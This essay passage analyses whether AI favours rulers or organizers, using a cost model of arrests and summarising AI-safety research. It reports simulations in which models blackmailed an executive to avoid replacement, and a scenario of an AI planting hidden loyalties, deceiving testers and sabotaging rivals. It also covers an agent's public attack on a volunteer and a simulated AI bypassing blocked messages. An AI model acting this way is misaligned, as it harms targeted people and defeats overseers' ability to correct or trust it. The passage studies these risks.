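Threats can depend on private information too. The FBI had to bug Martin Luther King's hotel rooms to get material it could use against him. An AI system with access to someone's files could easily search them for secrets. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. An AI system might help a ruler blackmail an organizer in the same way.

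### Needing fewer human helpers

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on their power. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him, and use AI workers to keep the economy running during a strike. Governments also lack the staff to use many of their legal powers. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against opponents and ignore everyone else's violations.

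In the tenants' example, this would reduce both costs of an arrest. Suppose AI cuts the cost of arresting and holding the organizer from 3,000 to 500, and the damage from a riot from 50,000 to 20,000. With a 0.1 chance of a riot, the expected cost of an arrest falls from 8,000 to 2,500. The ruler would then gain from the arrest if the chance of an adequate replacement was below 0.875, compared with 0.6 before.

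A ruler who doesn't need other people's help is also harder to hold to account. If AI systems did the work of the captains in Myerson's model, the captains could no longer bring down a leader who cheated them. Organizers might then have less reason to believe a ruler who offers them a lasting place in the government.

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that governments have deployed in important institutions. It is a forecast, with illustrative scenarios instead of data. The Chinese study offers modest evidence that AI can replace some helpers. Police departments hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, but a larger share of the new recruits did desk work, so the technology still needed human staff.

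### Where AI may help the ruler less

AI workers might make a strike less damaging without making people less angry about an arrest. A ruler could use AI to predict which arrests would provoke protests, but people who know he is watching have good reason to hide their opinions, so his predictions might be least reliable where people are most afraid. AI would probably do more to reduce backlash by helping him act quietly against organizers before the public has heard of them.

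The replacement of arrested leaders may be harder to overcome. AI could identify likely successors so that the ruler could arrest them along with the leader, but this works only if there are few of them. Suppose each arrest has an expected cost of 2,500, and after each one there is a 0.9 chance that another capable organizer comes forward. A ruler who arrested them all would expect to make ten arrests and spend 25,000 to avoid an expected loss of 20,000. A movement like Nepal's may also have no single person whose arrest would end the campaign.

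### An AI that quietly undermines rivals

A ruler might not need to arrest opponents if an AI could make them ineffective without anyone noticing. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how this might happen at a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. In 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will take control of his company. He has an AI secretly train OpenBrain's other AI systems to be loyal to him.
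2. The government creates a committee to oversee the company. Some members consider seizing more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.
3. The AI helps persuade the government to combine all American AI projects under OpenBrain's technology. Rival executives suspect a hidden loyalty and demand tests, but the AI deceives the testers, and officials put the executives' continued doubts down to envy.
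4. By late 2028 nearly every ambitious person relies on the AI for advice. It gives the chief executive better advice than his rivals, subtly sabotages them at important moments and promotes favorable stories about him on social media.

The rival executives could have organized resistance, but the AI removed their independent power and made their warnings unconvincing. Nobody went to prison, so the public had no arrest to protest. The FBI had hoped for a similar result when it tried to discredit King, but it needed many agents, and its files eventually became public.

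The scenario assumes that OpenBrain can give its AI systems the goals it wants, that other people can't reliably check those goals, that one company is well ahead of its competitors, and that its chief executive wants power. The project's members guess that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI is between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI does not itself take over.

#### Can it steer particular people?

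In the comments on the scenario, one reader objected that there was plenty of research on swaying large groups, but that they knew of no evidence for persuading particular people to do specific things, except perhaps through blackmail. Another doubted that subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of a takeover by more than about ten, which would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 100, and thought a larger push would probably be obvious to the people who were losing. The author replied that an AI with the political skill of the best humans could still succeed if it knew what everyone wanted and coordinated its influence over all of them.

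The objection is strong when success depends on a few determined people. An organizer who has already risked prison may ignore what a social media feed recommends. But when a campaign depends on what people expect of one another, swaying a large group can be enough to stop it. In the earlier example, tenants joined only if they put the chance of success above 0.4. An AI that lowered their estimate from 0.5 to 0.3 would keep them all at home, even if it could not influence the organizer.

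The AI Futures Project also points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as a misaligned one that was using him and would later turn on him. A ruler who relied on AI to suppress opponents might therefore be helping to remove the people best placed to organize against it.

### Tests in which models threatened someone

In simulations run in 2025, many AI models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports tests of 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude models. Each model managed email for a fictional firm. The emails showed that the executive planned to replace the model that day and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions also gave it a goal that the firm was abandoning. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed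 the executive in 96 percent of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him.

The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only option that would work. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and his superiors were out of reach. The emails also implied that his likely successors agreed with him, so getting him fired would achieve less than controlling him. A ruler faces the same choice between removing and controlling a leader when a movement has people ready to replace him. Because the researchers wrote this reasoning into the scenario, the results don't show that the models would have reached it on their own.

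The executive was not organizing a movement, and Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. If an AI tried this in reality, the executive might report the threat, which would give the company another reason to shut the AI down.

Later Claude models have done much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in it. But the models may have known it was a test. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, explains that the model often recognized the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed an earlier model's internal signs of this awareness, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. Anthropic also acknowledges that its methods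 can't yet rule out every situation in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

#### A public attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a free software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" in a post on its website. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to force him to reverse the decision. A news article about the attack then attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. In a post archived by the AI Incident Database, he complained that these had become part of the public record.

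It is unclear how independently the agent acted. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to a post copied by the Longterm Wiki. 404 Media warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of AI agents. Still, the case suggests that attacking someone's reputation could become easy enough to use against people who are not famous.

### AI as an aid to organizers

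AI can also do some of an organizer's work, such as writing and translating leaflets and keeping accounts. If it cut the tenants' fixed organizing costs from 2,000 to 500, the organizer's surplus would rise from 2,000 to 3,500. It would do less to reduce the largest expense, the 12,500 in rewards, because people would still have to give up their time and risk arrest.

AI's greater benefit may be to help the campaign survive an arrest. If AI enabled any committed tenant to run the campaign, the chance of an adequate replacement would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5, as it did with a trained deputy, and the ruler would still gain from an arrest. If AI also helped ordinary tenants make their case, raising the chance of finding someone inspiring from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of an adequate replacement would be 0.7. The ruler would then no longer gain from an arrest at its original cost, but would still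 gain at the lower cost described above.

In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an AI did something close to an organizer's job. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was exaggerating the safety of a new model. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its messages to outsiders, Claude turned to a hesitant junior researcher. It gave her documents, told her that researchers elsewhere were already asking similar questions, and promised she would not be alone. It also warned her that she could lose her job. Claude helped her write a question, which she eventually posted on a channel shared with other companies.

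The assistant made acting easier and changed what the researcher expected of others, as human organizers do. But the researcher was played by another AI following the experimenters' instructions, so the simulation is not evidence that a real employee would have agreed. An AI with these skills could also use them for someone else's purposes, and the people it organized might not know whom they were helping. In a footnote to its scenario, the AI Futures Project imagines OpenBrain's AI weakening a rival country, China, by coordinating a mass movement against its Communist Party.

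Whether AI helps organizers or rulers more will depend partly on who has access to it. Forethought argues that a small group would find it hard to seize power if everyone had the same AI capabilities, because others could keep it in check, and recommends sharing these capabilities widely where that is safe. But a movement that relies on one company's AI has a new weakness, because a ruler could press the company to detect and ban the movement's organizers, just as OpenAI could detect and ban the people building a tool to monitor protests.
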